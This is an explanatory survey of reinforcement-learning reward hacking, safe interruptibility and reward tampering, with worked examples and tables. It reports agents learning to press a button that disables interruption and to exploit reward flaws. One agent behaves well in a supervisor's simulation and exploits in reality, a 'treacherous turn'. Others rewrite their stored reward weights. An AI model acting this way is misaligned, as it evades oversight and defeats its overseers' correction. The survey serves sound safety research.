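Reward hacking occurred in some cases even though the proxy and intended rewards were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation by running two versions of a policy 30 times each, one from the first 1 percent of training and one with the highest proxy return. The correlation was positive in most cases. It was lower in the trained version than in the early one, but still high. The only negative correlation was for average speed at the merge, where the hacking was also worst.

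Laidlaw and colleagues also compared rewards based on speed and commute time in the traffic simulator, but found a clear positive correlation. They measured it over the individual states and actions of cars driven by a model of human behaviour. When people drive normally, high speeds usually mean a clear road and a short journey, but among policies that differ mainly in whether they let cars merge, they mean that cars are stuck on the ramp. Designers who check a proxy against ordinary driving may therefore find a good correlation that disappears once training changes the driving.

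Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect a bad policy without seeing the intended reward. They gave it a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour. For the speed proxy at the merge, this network had a single hidden layer of four units. The program ran the suspect policy in the simulator and, at each step, measured how far apart the two policies' action probabilities were, using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance. It then scored the suspect policy by the mean or the range of these distances over the run.

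Each result below is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing would give 50 percent.

| Proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one area | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
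| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task. The two mean distances did little better than guessing on the proxy that led to stopped cars. The range did best on that proxy and on COVID, perhaps because those policies differ from the trusted one at a few decisive moments and otherwise behave much like it. But the sets of policies are small, and a designer without labelled examples would not know which detector to choose.

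### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated what a proxy would have to be like for value inversions to be impossible. They call two rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy can treat two policies as equal when the intended reward does not. Two rewards are also unhackable if they rank all policies identically, in which case they are equivalent, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

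Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The intended reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because the kitchen it ignores is worth no more than either room it counts. In this example, a designer can safely leave rooms out as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any one room that remains.

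The proxy is safe only if the robot acts without randomness. Suppose the robot can also follow a policy of cleaning only the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleaning nothing. This policy earns an average of 0.9 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the intended reward. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, which is a value inversion.

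Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their first theorem applies to any finite environment and any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. This is because return is linear in visit counts. The visit counts of an open set of policies fill a small solid region, and each reward's return rises fastest in one direction. If the two directions differ, scaling both to length 1 and subtracting the second from the first gives a new direction, and a small step along it raises the first return and lowers the second.

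The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return also contain an open set. It also remains if we consider only nearly deterministic policies. A proxy avoids this problem only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, as it would if a designer had only rescaled the intended reward or added potential-based hints. But designers usually use a proxy because they can't measure or write down everything that matters, so it will almost always rank some policies differently. Learning algorithms also commonly randomise to explore, so the relevant set of policies is rich.

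The second theorem is more encouraging. It says that on a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, every reward can be paired with a non-trivial reward so that the pair is unhackable but not equivalent. Skalse and colleagues required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed in 2026 that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. With this extra condition, the theorem holds. If there are only two policies, for example, any two non-trivial rewards either rank them the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite ways, which makes them hackable. The same is true of any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one line, since a linear return can only rise in one direction along the line or the other.

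Neither theorem shows which failure will occur. The inversion may be tiny, and training may never reach it. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes complex behaviour that would score very well under the intended reward but poorly under the proxy, which an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to discover. The theorems cover finite environments, whereas the traffic and glucose simulators have continuous states. If the first theorem carries over, all nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested are hackable, including the four that did no harm as networks grew.

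### How much can be lost

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied cases in which the intended return rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated small environments, such as grids, trees and random transition models, and drew pairs of rewards at random. They blended each pair to create proxies at different distances from the intended reward, and optimised them with increasing pressure. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, we can't infer from this figure how often carefully chosen proxies will fail.

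In this explanation, the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the direction of the proxy reward. As long as the angle between the proxy and intended rewards is less than 90 degrees, the intended return rises as well. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return. That direction may lower the intended return.

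This gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the angle between the proxy and intended rewards is at most θ, and the next step is at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, the angle between the step and the intended reward is φ + θ, so the step can lower the intended return once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. Since the proxy return rises in proportion to cos φ, training should stop when its gain per unit of change in the visit counts falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. If θ is 30 degrees, this threshold is half the steepest possible gain.

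The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even though most would still be rising. The rule also requires a correct upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the agent may do as badly as with no rule.

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the angle with a correlation r, measured over what a reference policy visits. They introduced the stricter definition of reward hacking given earlier, and they call a proxy hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less intended reward than the reference policy, which is a narrower use of the word than that of Skalse and colleagues. Let x be the agent's improvement over the reference policy in proxy return, measured in standard deviations. Let D be the chi-squared divergence,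 which takes the squared difference between the two policies' visit frequencies for each state and action, divides it by the reference policy's frequency, and adds up the results. They prove that

improvement in intended return ≥ (x − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

with the intended return also in standard deviations. For r = 0.8, x = 2 and D = 9, the intended return must improve by at least 0.25. If the agent gets the same proxy return by behaving less like the reference policy, so that D = 16, the lower limit is −0.5 and the agent may have done harm. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on a highway ramp, so a policy that does this has a very large D, and the formula guarantees nothing about it. If a policy does something that the reference policy never does, the theorem doesn't apply.

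The researchers therefore penalised √D during training. Language model training usually compares action probabilities, but they argue for comparing visits instead. In the glucose simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that each action looks almost the same as the reference policy's, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They tested chi-squared and another divergence, and the table gives the best result for any penalty on visits. All figures are median intended returns over five runs.

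| Simulator | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty on visits | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement possible from training on the intended reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but about a fifth in the COVID environment. The COVID proxy leaves out political cost, and staying close to the reference policy can limit the resulting damage but can't train the agent to reduce that cost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the strength of the penalty was chosen by looking at the intended return, which designers can't do if they don't know the intended reward.

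That paper, from April 2026, trains the agent against the worst of all the rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Its lower limit on the improvement is

r x − √(1 − r²) × √(D − x²)

which gives 0.26 and −0.48 in the two examples above. This limit is never lower than the earlier one. However, a little algebra shows that both are positive under exactly the same condition, x > √((1 − r²)D), so the newer formula doesn't guarantee an improvement in any case where the older one failed to. The condition is also the stopping rule again in another form. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle between the rewards, and x/√D is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the change in behaviour, with distances weighted by how often the reference policy visits each state and action.

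The robust method had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected, since it trains for the worst case. In both traffic and COVID, its returns also had a higher average and lower variance over 1,000 sampled rewards at most correlations. A second version, which assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, lost much of its advantage when the evaluation included features missing from the proxy. The researchers had no principled way of choosing r, so they tried several values and settled on 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for COVID and 0.9 for glucose. They also had to exclude from the scores any runs that reached states and actions the reference policy never visits.

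*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead discounts rewards where value estimates or human raters disagree. This would probably not help at the merge, where the speed readings are accurate and nobody disputes them.

### Solving for the best policy instead of extrapolating

Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, because the abrupt drops came with little warning. If every small network merges, there are no stopped cars to extrapolate from. But before training the large network, designers can also consider the optimal policy for the proxy. If larger networks come closer to that policy, it indicates how their behaviour will tend to change, even when the small networks show no sign of it.

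At the merge, designers could write two policies by hand, one that merges and one that stops, and run both in the simulator. This would require no training, only a measurement of how fast highway traffic flows when no car joins it. Someone would still have to think of stopping, but a simple search over accelerations would include braking to a halt. I therefore think designers could have predicted the stopped car failure.

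The COVID simulator is harder to solve, but the agent has only three actions and five levels of restrictions. Designers could test rules such as "raise restrictions when positive tests exceed a threshold" and see which threshold earns the most proxy reward. If the lowest thresholds do best, they can predict early restrictions. A planner with access to the simulator's true infection numbers, which the agent never observes, would also give an upper limit on what any agent could earn. But designers who had forgotten about political cost would probably have welcomed the result, because early restrictions, unlike a car stuck on a ramp, look wrong only to someone who already has that cost in mind.

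Karwowski and colleagues could compute optimal policies because their environments were small. In a simulator with continuous positions and speeds, designers have to approximate, and an approximate solver may miss the policy that a large network later finds. Knowing the optimal policy also doesn't tell designers how large a network has to be before its behaviour changes. Training settings matter too, as Deng and colleagues found for language models (discussed in a later section).

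This kind of prediction can also be too pessimistic, as in Riverraid. Halting the plane earns a high proxy reward, so a solver with access to the simulator might well have predicted that agents would do it. Some agents did, but the larger networks typically kept flying and scored well in the game.

### What the researchers knew before training

Pan and colleagues built the faults into their proxy rewards, so they had reason to expect some reward hacking. But they present the stopped cars and the early restrictions as findings, and they explain both by looking at how trained agents behaved. They also ran their detectors on policies that had already been trained.

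Skalse and colleagues published their theorems later in 2022. Anyone who had known them beforehand could have predicted that value inversions exist, but not that cars would stop at the merge or that the misweighted COVID proxy would be harmless. Laidlaw and colleagues and the robust method's designers worked with simulators already known to produce reward hacking. Their formulas can be applied to a policy before deployment, but they only bound how much intended reward it can lose and don't describe what it will do. From the start, the simulator contained the facts needed to predict the stopped car, namely how many cars were on the highway and how much a merging car slowed them.

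## Agents that are interrupted

In the cases so far, we could work out from the reward and the simulator's rules which behaviour earns the most reward. When a supervisor sometimes overrides the agent's actions, we also need to know the agent's learning algorithm to predict what it will learn, because two standard algorithms can learn different behaviour from the same reward in the same environment.

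Leike and colleagues observed this in a gridworld that represents a warehouse. The agent has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor. When it steps on one tile of the corridor, an interruption mechanism has a 50 percent chance of holding it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the mechanism, but going there makes the path longer. The agent receives 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If the direct path takes ten steps, for example, the agent's total reward is 40 if it isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, an average of −30. If it used the button, its total would be nearly 40 every time.

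The researchers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so it should leave the button alone. A2C learned to press it, while Rainbow did not and kept walking into the corridor. A year earlier, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had worked out which classic learning rules would ignore interruptions.

### Three learners at one corridor

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10 and there is no discounting. The straight path leads through a corridor where a supervisor stops the agent half the time, and the agent then gets 0. A detour past a button reduces the reward by 2 but removes the interruption. If the agent includes interruptions in its estimates, the straight path is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the detour is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If it ignores them, the straight path is worth 10, which is more than the detour's 8.

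Q-learning, the method on which Rainbow builds, keeps a table with an entry for every state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards

r + γ × (highest entry for s′)

In the corridor the agent can go on or stand still, and the supervisor interrupts by making it stand still. If each update changes the entry for the action the agent actually carried out, the entry for going on settles at 10 and the entry for standing still at 0. An interruption only adds evidence that standing still earns nothing. The entry for taking the straight path is set to the higher of the two, 10, so the agent goes straight and earns 5 on average.

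Sarsa also keeps a table, but it moves each entry towards

r + γ × (entry for s′ and the next action)

Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action. If the "next action" is the one the agent carries out, half of the updates for the straight path use 10 and half use 0, so the entry for that path settles at 5 and the agent takes the detour. If it is the action the agent's own policy picks, every update uses 10 and the agent goes straight.

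Evolution strategies don't use a table. They run many slightly different policies for whole episodes, add up each one's reward, and shift towards the policies that earned more. Policies that go straight earn 5 on average and policies that take the detour earn 8, so evolution strategies learn to take the detour.

| Learning rule | Straight path | Detour | Choice | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
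| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Straight | 5 |
| Sarsa, next action from the agent's policy | 10 | 8 | Straight | 5 |
| Sarsa, next action as carried out | 5 | 8 | Detour | 8 |
| Evolution strategies | 5 | 8 | Detour | 8 |
| Q-learning, recording the proposed action | 5 | 8 | Detour | 8 |

The last row shows that the result depends on which action the software credits. If the agent proposes to go on, the supervisor makes it stand still, and the software credits the outcome to "go on", that entry averages 10 and 0, and Q-learning takes the detour too. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation slightly so that when the mechanism replaced Rainbow's move left with a move up, the update went to "up".

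If a goal is worth G and the probability of interruption is p, a learner that counts interruptions will give up as much as pG in reward to remove them, which is 5 in the example. A learner that ignores interruptions will give up nothing to remove them.

### Keeping the interruption out of the task

Orseau and Armstrong begin with the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. When the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, and it gets no reward. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it learns to stay indoors and sort boxes, even though its owners set the rewards so that it would go out. The bias comes from the interruptions during training, not from an error in the reward.

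"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. It defines interruptions using a function that determines when to interrupt, a probability θ that the interruption takes effect, and a policy the agent follows while interrupted. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 during training while the learned policy still approaches the one that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

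The probability of interruption, θ, can't start at 1, because an agent that is interrupted every time never learns what would have happened next. In one schedule that meets the conditions of the proof, the rate of random exploration falls as c / log t and θ rises as 1 − c′ / log t, where t is the number of steps and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. The counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in a state where it is never interrupted and receive a reward of 0.9 per step, or receive 1 per step by also visiting a state where the supervisor may force an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, the returns are 1.8 and 2. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, the higher return falls to at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay in the first state.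 A small change, called Safe Sarsa, fixes this by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy.

Safe interruptibility isn't always what people want. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off at 2 a.m. every night. It should plan for the interruption, for example by not starting a job it can't finish. They think scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

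### The chosen policy and the executed policy

Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory from interruptions to anything that makes an agent's actions differ from the ones its policy selects. That includes safety constraints, worn motors and the errors that creep in when engineers compress a policy to fit small hardware. They add one function to the Markov decision process:

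P(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s, given that its policy is π

In an ordinary decision process, this probability is π(a | s), the one the policy gives. In the corridor, the agent goes on with probability 1 under the chosen policy and 0.5 under the executed policy. Langlois and Everitt call these the virtual and empirical policies, respectively. The function takes the whole policy as input, so it can also describe a supervisor who stops the agent in one place because of what its policy would do in another.

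Researchers can define what a learning algorithm should find in an ordinary decision process in several equivalent ways. These definitions are no longer equivalent once a supervisor can modify the agent's actions.

One approach is to search for the policy with the highest average return, as evolution strategies do directly. They measure the return with the supervisor's changes in force, so those changes affect which policy is selected.

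Q-learning instead looks for a table that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)

This equation contains the reward and the transition model but not the function that modifies actions, so it is the same as the equation for an environment without a supervisor and has the same solution. The proof is little more than this observation, but it covers every kind of modification, including those that depend on the whole policy.

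Sarsa looks for a table that gives the value of a policy, and for a policy that always picks the highest entry in that table. The equation averages over the next action, which can come from either the chosen policy or the executed policy. If it comes from the chosen policy, the supervisor has no effect on the equation, and the solution is the same as for Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt call this version Virtual Sarsa, and Safe Sarsa uses its update. If the next action comes from the executed policy, the table gives true values under supervision, but the agent still picks the highest entry as though nobody could override that choice. This version, Empirical Sarsa, therefore accounts for later interruptions but not for any at the present step.

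Influence diagrams show the same differences. Langlois and Everitt draw the supervisor's rule as a chance event with one arrow to the policy, since training lets the policy depend on the rule, and another to the action carried out. An agent has a response incentive if it can raise its return by making its decision depend on some event, here the supervisor's rule. This requires two paths from the rule to the same reward, one through the policy and one that bypasses it. If the paths meet before reaching any state, the agent may gain by choosing actions, or a policy, that don't set off the supervisor. If they meet at a state or later, it may gain by moving to states where supervision matters less, for example by pressing the button. The diagram for reward maximisation allows both kinds of avoidance, the one for Empirical Sarsa allows only the second, and the one for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa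 allows neither.

### When the tables converge

These results describe solutions to equations, which an algorithm might not reach. Langlois and Everitt prove that algorithms that store their values in a table do reach them under three conditions. Rewards must be bounded, the step sizes of the updates must shrink at a suitable rate (such as 1/n at the nth visit to an entry), and the agent must carry out every action in every state infinitely often. For both versions of Sarsa, random exploration must also fade, so that the policy ends up picking the action with the highest entry.

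The exploration condition is the hardest to meet because it counts only actions the agent carries out, and a supervisor may prevent the ones it requires. If the supervisor in the corridor interrupts every time, the agent never continues past that point, and a table entry that started at 0 stays at 0. Q-learning then values the straight path at 0 and the detour at 8, so it learns to press the button. A supervisor who stops a robot at every cliff edge also fails to meet the condition, because the proof would require the robot to go over the edge occasionally.

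Another problem with empirical Sarsa is that its equations may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one decision and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the supervisor replaces it with action 2. If the policy picks action 3 with any probability below 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always pick it. Once it does, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 and the agent should switch to action 1, so no policy is consistent with the action values it produces.

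### A supervisor who runs a simulation first

Langlois and Everitt built an environment to distinguish between the algorithms. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but with probability 0.1 it ends up in the other one. In either place, it can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, for 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the agent's reward by 3.

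Each algorithm was trained 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
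| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began with the intended behaviour because of the order in which the software broke ties, and earned nearly 2. Training then made them worse. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned that exploiting earns more reward than the intended behaviour in both reality and the simulation. This is true if nobody intervenes, but the supervisor repeatedly caught them. Empirical Sarsa learned to expect bad outcomes in reality and switched to the simulation, which is unsupervised.

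Evolution strategies needed far more training data but found the highest-reward policy, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until the stakes are higher. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable, even though they get the least reward, because the supervisor can see from their failures that something is wrong with the reward.

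They also ran the four algorithms in the off-switch world, slightly changed so that whether the agent is interrupted depends only on where it is and whether it has pressed the button. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between pressing the button and not pressing it, probably because the step size was fixed in this experiment. With a shrinking step size, the algorithms had been extremely slow to learn how bad a permanent interruption is.

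### On-policy and off-policy learning

Leike and colleagues explained their agents' different responses to interruption by the standard distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa or A2C, learns the value of the policy it is following. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about the best policy while following another. On this account, on-policy algorithms adapt to interruptions, and off-policy algorithms ignore them because they can learn from data produced by a different policy.

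Langlois and Everitt showed that this rule doesn't predict the behaviour. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy by the usual classification, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they behave differently from each other in the simulation experiment. Virtual Sarsa could be reclassified as off-policy, since it evaluates the chosen policy while its data come from the executed one, but this would make the rule fit only Sarsa and wouldn't explain the difference between Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. A more reliable predictor is which equation an algorithm solves and whether the supervisor's changes appear in it.

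Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several steps before using its estimate of later rewards. In their 2017 experiments, Leike and colleagues reduced this to one step because longer sums brought in some on-policy behaviour. If an update for the straight path adds up two steps of reward, it includes the reward received in the corridor, which is 10 half the time and 0 half the time. The estimate for that path then falls to 5, and the algorithm takes the detour, even though most textbooks would call it off-policy.

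### Ignoring damage as well as interruptions

An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's changes also ignores changes that it should avoid. In a second gridworld, Leike and colleagues placed a flask of whisky on the way to a gold coin. The agent gets a reward of 5 for the whisky and 50 for the coin, but after drinking the whisky it acts at random 90 percent of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update walked around it, as did an ordinary Rainbow that added up three steps of reward.

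Q-learning estimates the value of drinking the whisky as if the agent would then walk straight to the coin, which it can seldom do after drinking. The estimate therefore includes the 5 points for the whisky but not the harm it does to the agent's later performance. The same problem would arise with a robot that can wear out its own motors.

In Langlois and Everitt's smaller version of this world, the two algorithms that had left the button alone in the off-switch world drank the whisky, and the two that had pressed the button avoided the whisky, so none of the four did what the designers wanted in both worlds.

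Designers can make Q-learning ignore the supervisor's interruptions but account for the whisky by choosing which action to record. For interruptions, they would record the action carried out, so that Q-learning ignores the change. For the whisky, they would record the action proposed, so that the change becomes part of the transition model and Q-learning takes it into account. This works only if the change depends only on the state and what the policy would do there, so it would not work for the supervisor who runs a simulation first. Designers would also have to know about each kind of damage beforehand to record the right action.

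### Deep networks and policy gradients

The convergence proofs cover agents that store their values in a table. Rainbow uses a neural network, so its indifference to the button is evidence that the result can carry over. That evidence comes from one small gridworld and a network with two layers of 100 units. In a table, an entry that the agent never visits keeps its starting value. A network extrapolates from similar states instead, and its estimates may be badly wrong. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports this problem in a task where the agent must move a cart to a target while a safety controller pulls it back to a different position. When the safety controller took over frequently and completely, the value network seems to have extrapolated wrongly, and learning stalled. Smoothly blending the two controllers' actions avoided this.

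Policy-gradient methods, which include A2C and PPO, are further from the theory. They adjust action probabilities directly, raising the probability of actions that led to a higher return than expected. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest one, REINFORCE, on a single choice between actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the modification favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies learned to put most of the probability on the worst action, so the modification favoured the best one, and earned 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt left explaining this result to future work.

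The behaviour of a policy-gradient method in the corridor is easier to predict. A2C trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each state under the behaviour that actually occurs. Half the visits to the corridor end with a return of 0, so the critic's estimate there falls to 5. Going straight then has a lower estimated return than the detour, which fits what A2C did in the gridworld.

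Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested the modified-action process with deep networks in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They trained a simulated drone to reach a destination while avoiding other aircraft. The drone often has incomplete information about the traffic, so its network has a memory that summarises what it has observed. Supervisors temporarily take over the steering. Some fly sensibly, while one steers towards the nearest aircraft and turns away only just before they would collide.

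Conrad and colleagues found that interruptions left less usable information about the task in the network's memory and led to more collisions after the drone regained control. They gave the network the action it had proposed and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Of the three designs they tried, the best reduced collisions after interruptions by 74 percent and mission failures due to interruptions by 69 percent, and it did no worse than the ordinary network when nobody interrupted. The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover this problem, since they assume that the agent observes the full state and needs no memory. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that decides from its complete history, in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. But that agent is uncomputable and, unlike the drone,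 doesn't have to compress its history into a learned memory.

During training, Conrad and colleagues leave interrupted steps out of the update to the drone's action probabilities, because the drone did not choose those actions. This doesn't make the drone safely interruptible. The critic still learns from what happened under the supervisor, so its estimate for the corridor would still be 5. The update also includes the decision to enter the corridor, because the drone makes that decision before the interruption. A drone trained this way would therefore take the detour, much like Empirical Sarsa. Conrad and colleagues could not have seen this in their experiments, because the interruptions in training came at random times and the drone could not prevent them.

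Other methods deliberately make interruptions affect what the agent learns. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called RLIF, which gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene. This makes sense if people intervene only when the agent is doing badly. But in the corridor, a penalty of more than 4 per interruption would make even Q-learning take the detour, since half the penalty counts against the straight path and the detour reduces the reward by only 2.

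*SafeExplorer* (2026) proposes a policy gradient for training with recovery interventions and describes it as unbiased. An unbiased gradient may still lead the agent to the button, depending on which return it estimates. If the return includes the interventions, the detour is still better. Only a gradient for the return without interventions would favour the straight path.

### What the update rule predicted

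Orseau and Armstrong published their theorems before Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow in the off-switch world, and Leike and colleagues cite them as having predicted the result. The prediction was specific and could have failed, since the proof does not cover Rainbow's neural network. However, it depended on the code change that made Rainbow record executed actions. The prediction for A2C was looser, because Orseau and Armstrong had proved their negative result for Sarsa and left policy-search methods open.

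Langlois and Everitt already knew how Q-learning and Sarsa behave in the gridworlds, so their theory explained those results after the fact. Experiments confirmed the theory's predictions for Virtual Sarsa and evolution strategies, although Langlois and Everitt had designed the simulation environment to bring out differences between the algorithms. They had no prediction for REINFORCE.

The policy with the highest return presses the button, but Rainbow does not. Looking for that policy would have revealed the circling boat and the stopped car, but it gives the wrong prediction for Rainbow. Both agents had the same reward and environment, so to predict which of them would press the button, designers needed to know each agent's update rule and which action the software recorded.

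## Agents that change their own reward signal

The agent in the off-switch world could disable the mechanism that interrupted it. Some agents can also change the mechanism that produces their reward. The boat in CoastRunners had to hit targets to raise its score, because the program that kept the score was outside the game. If the boat could have edited the score directly, it could have raised it without hitting the targets in the lagoon.

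Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for cases where an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. An agent can tamper with the function that turns a state into a number, or with the information this function receives. They mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, so an agent could in principle set its own score. The term doesn't cover agents like the boat, which exploit a badly chosen reward but leave the process that produces it intact.

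### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, so the intended reward weights are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two tiles in the grid store these weights, and a weight flips between −1 and 1 whenever the agent steps on its tile. The weights start reversed, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. A user on another tile resets both weights to their intended values when the agent passes. The agent should therefore pass the user, stay off the two weight tiles and collect diamonds.

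The environment contains one diamond and two rocks. With both weights at 1, having all three objects in the goal area gives a reward of 3 per step, whereas the best possible reward under the intended weights is 1 per step. An optimal agent therefore sets both weights to 1 and brings all three objects into the goal area, for which the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1 per step. Everitt and colleagues derived this behaviour for an agent that plans perfectly, and did not train one.

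### Tracing the path through the stored weights

As in the delivery robot's influence diagram, an agent can gain by influencing a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The arrows on a directed path all point the same way. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives A ← B → C as an example of a path that is not directed. A and C may rise and fall together because both depend on B, but changing A does not affect C.

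To apply this test to the stored weights, we look for an arrow from an action to the weights and another from the weights to a reward. The first arrow exists because a move can take the agent onto a switch and change the weights at the next step. The second exists because the program multiplies by the weights to compute the reward. The path action → weights → reward is therefore complete, and the agent may get more reward by tampering with the weights. The designers wanted the agent to get its reward through a different path, action → positions of the objects → reward.

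If the designers moved the weights to a computer that the agent's actions could not affect, the first arrow would disappear, and so would the incentive. Even if the path were complete, the agent would gain nothing by changing a stored function that already gave the maximum reward in every state.

Whether tampering earns more reward than the intended task depends on the length of the episode, the time tampering takes and the rewards available before and after it. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps without discounting, and the agent can deliver a diamond every 4 steps for a reward of 1 each. Collecting diamonds then earns 5. The agent can instead spend 8 steps altering the stored reward function, which afterwards gives a reward of 1 on every step regardless of what the agent does. This earns 12, so an agent that maximises the reward it receives will tamper. It would do so even if the alteration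 took 14 steps, since the remaining 6 steps would earn 6. In a 10-step episode, however, both of the original plans would earn 2, so designers who tested the agent only in short episodes might never see it tamper.

### Planning with the present reward function

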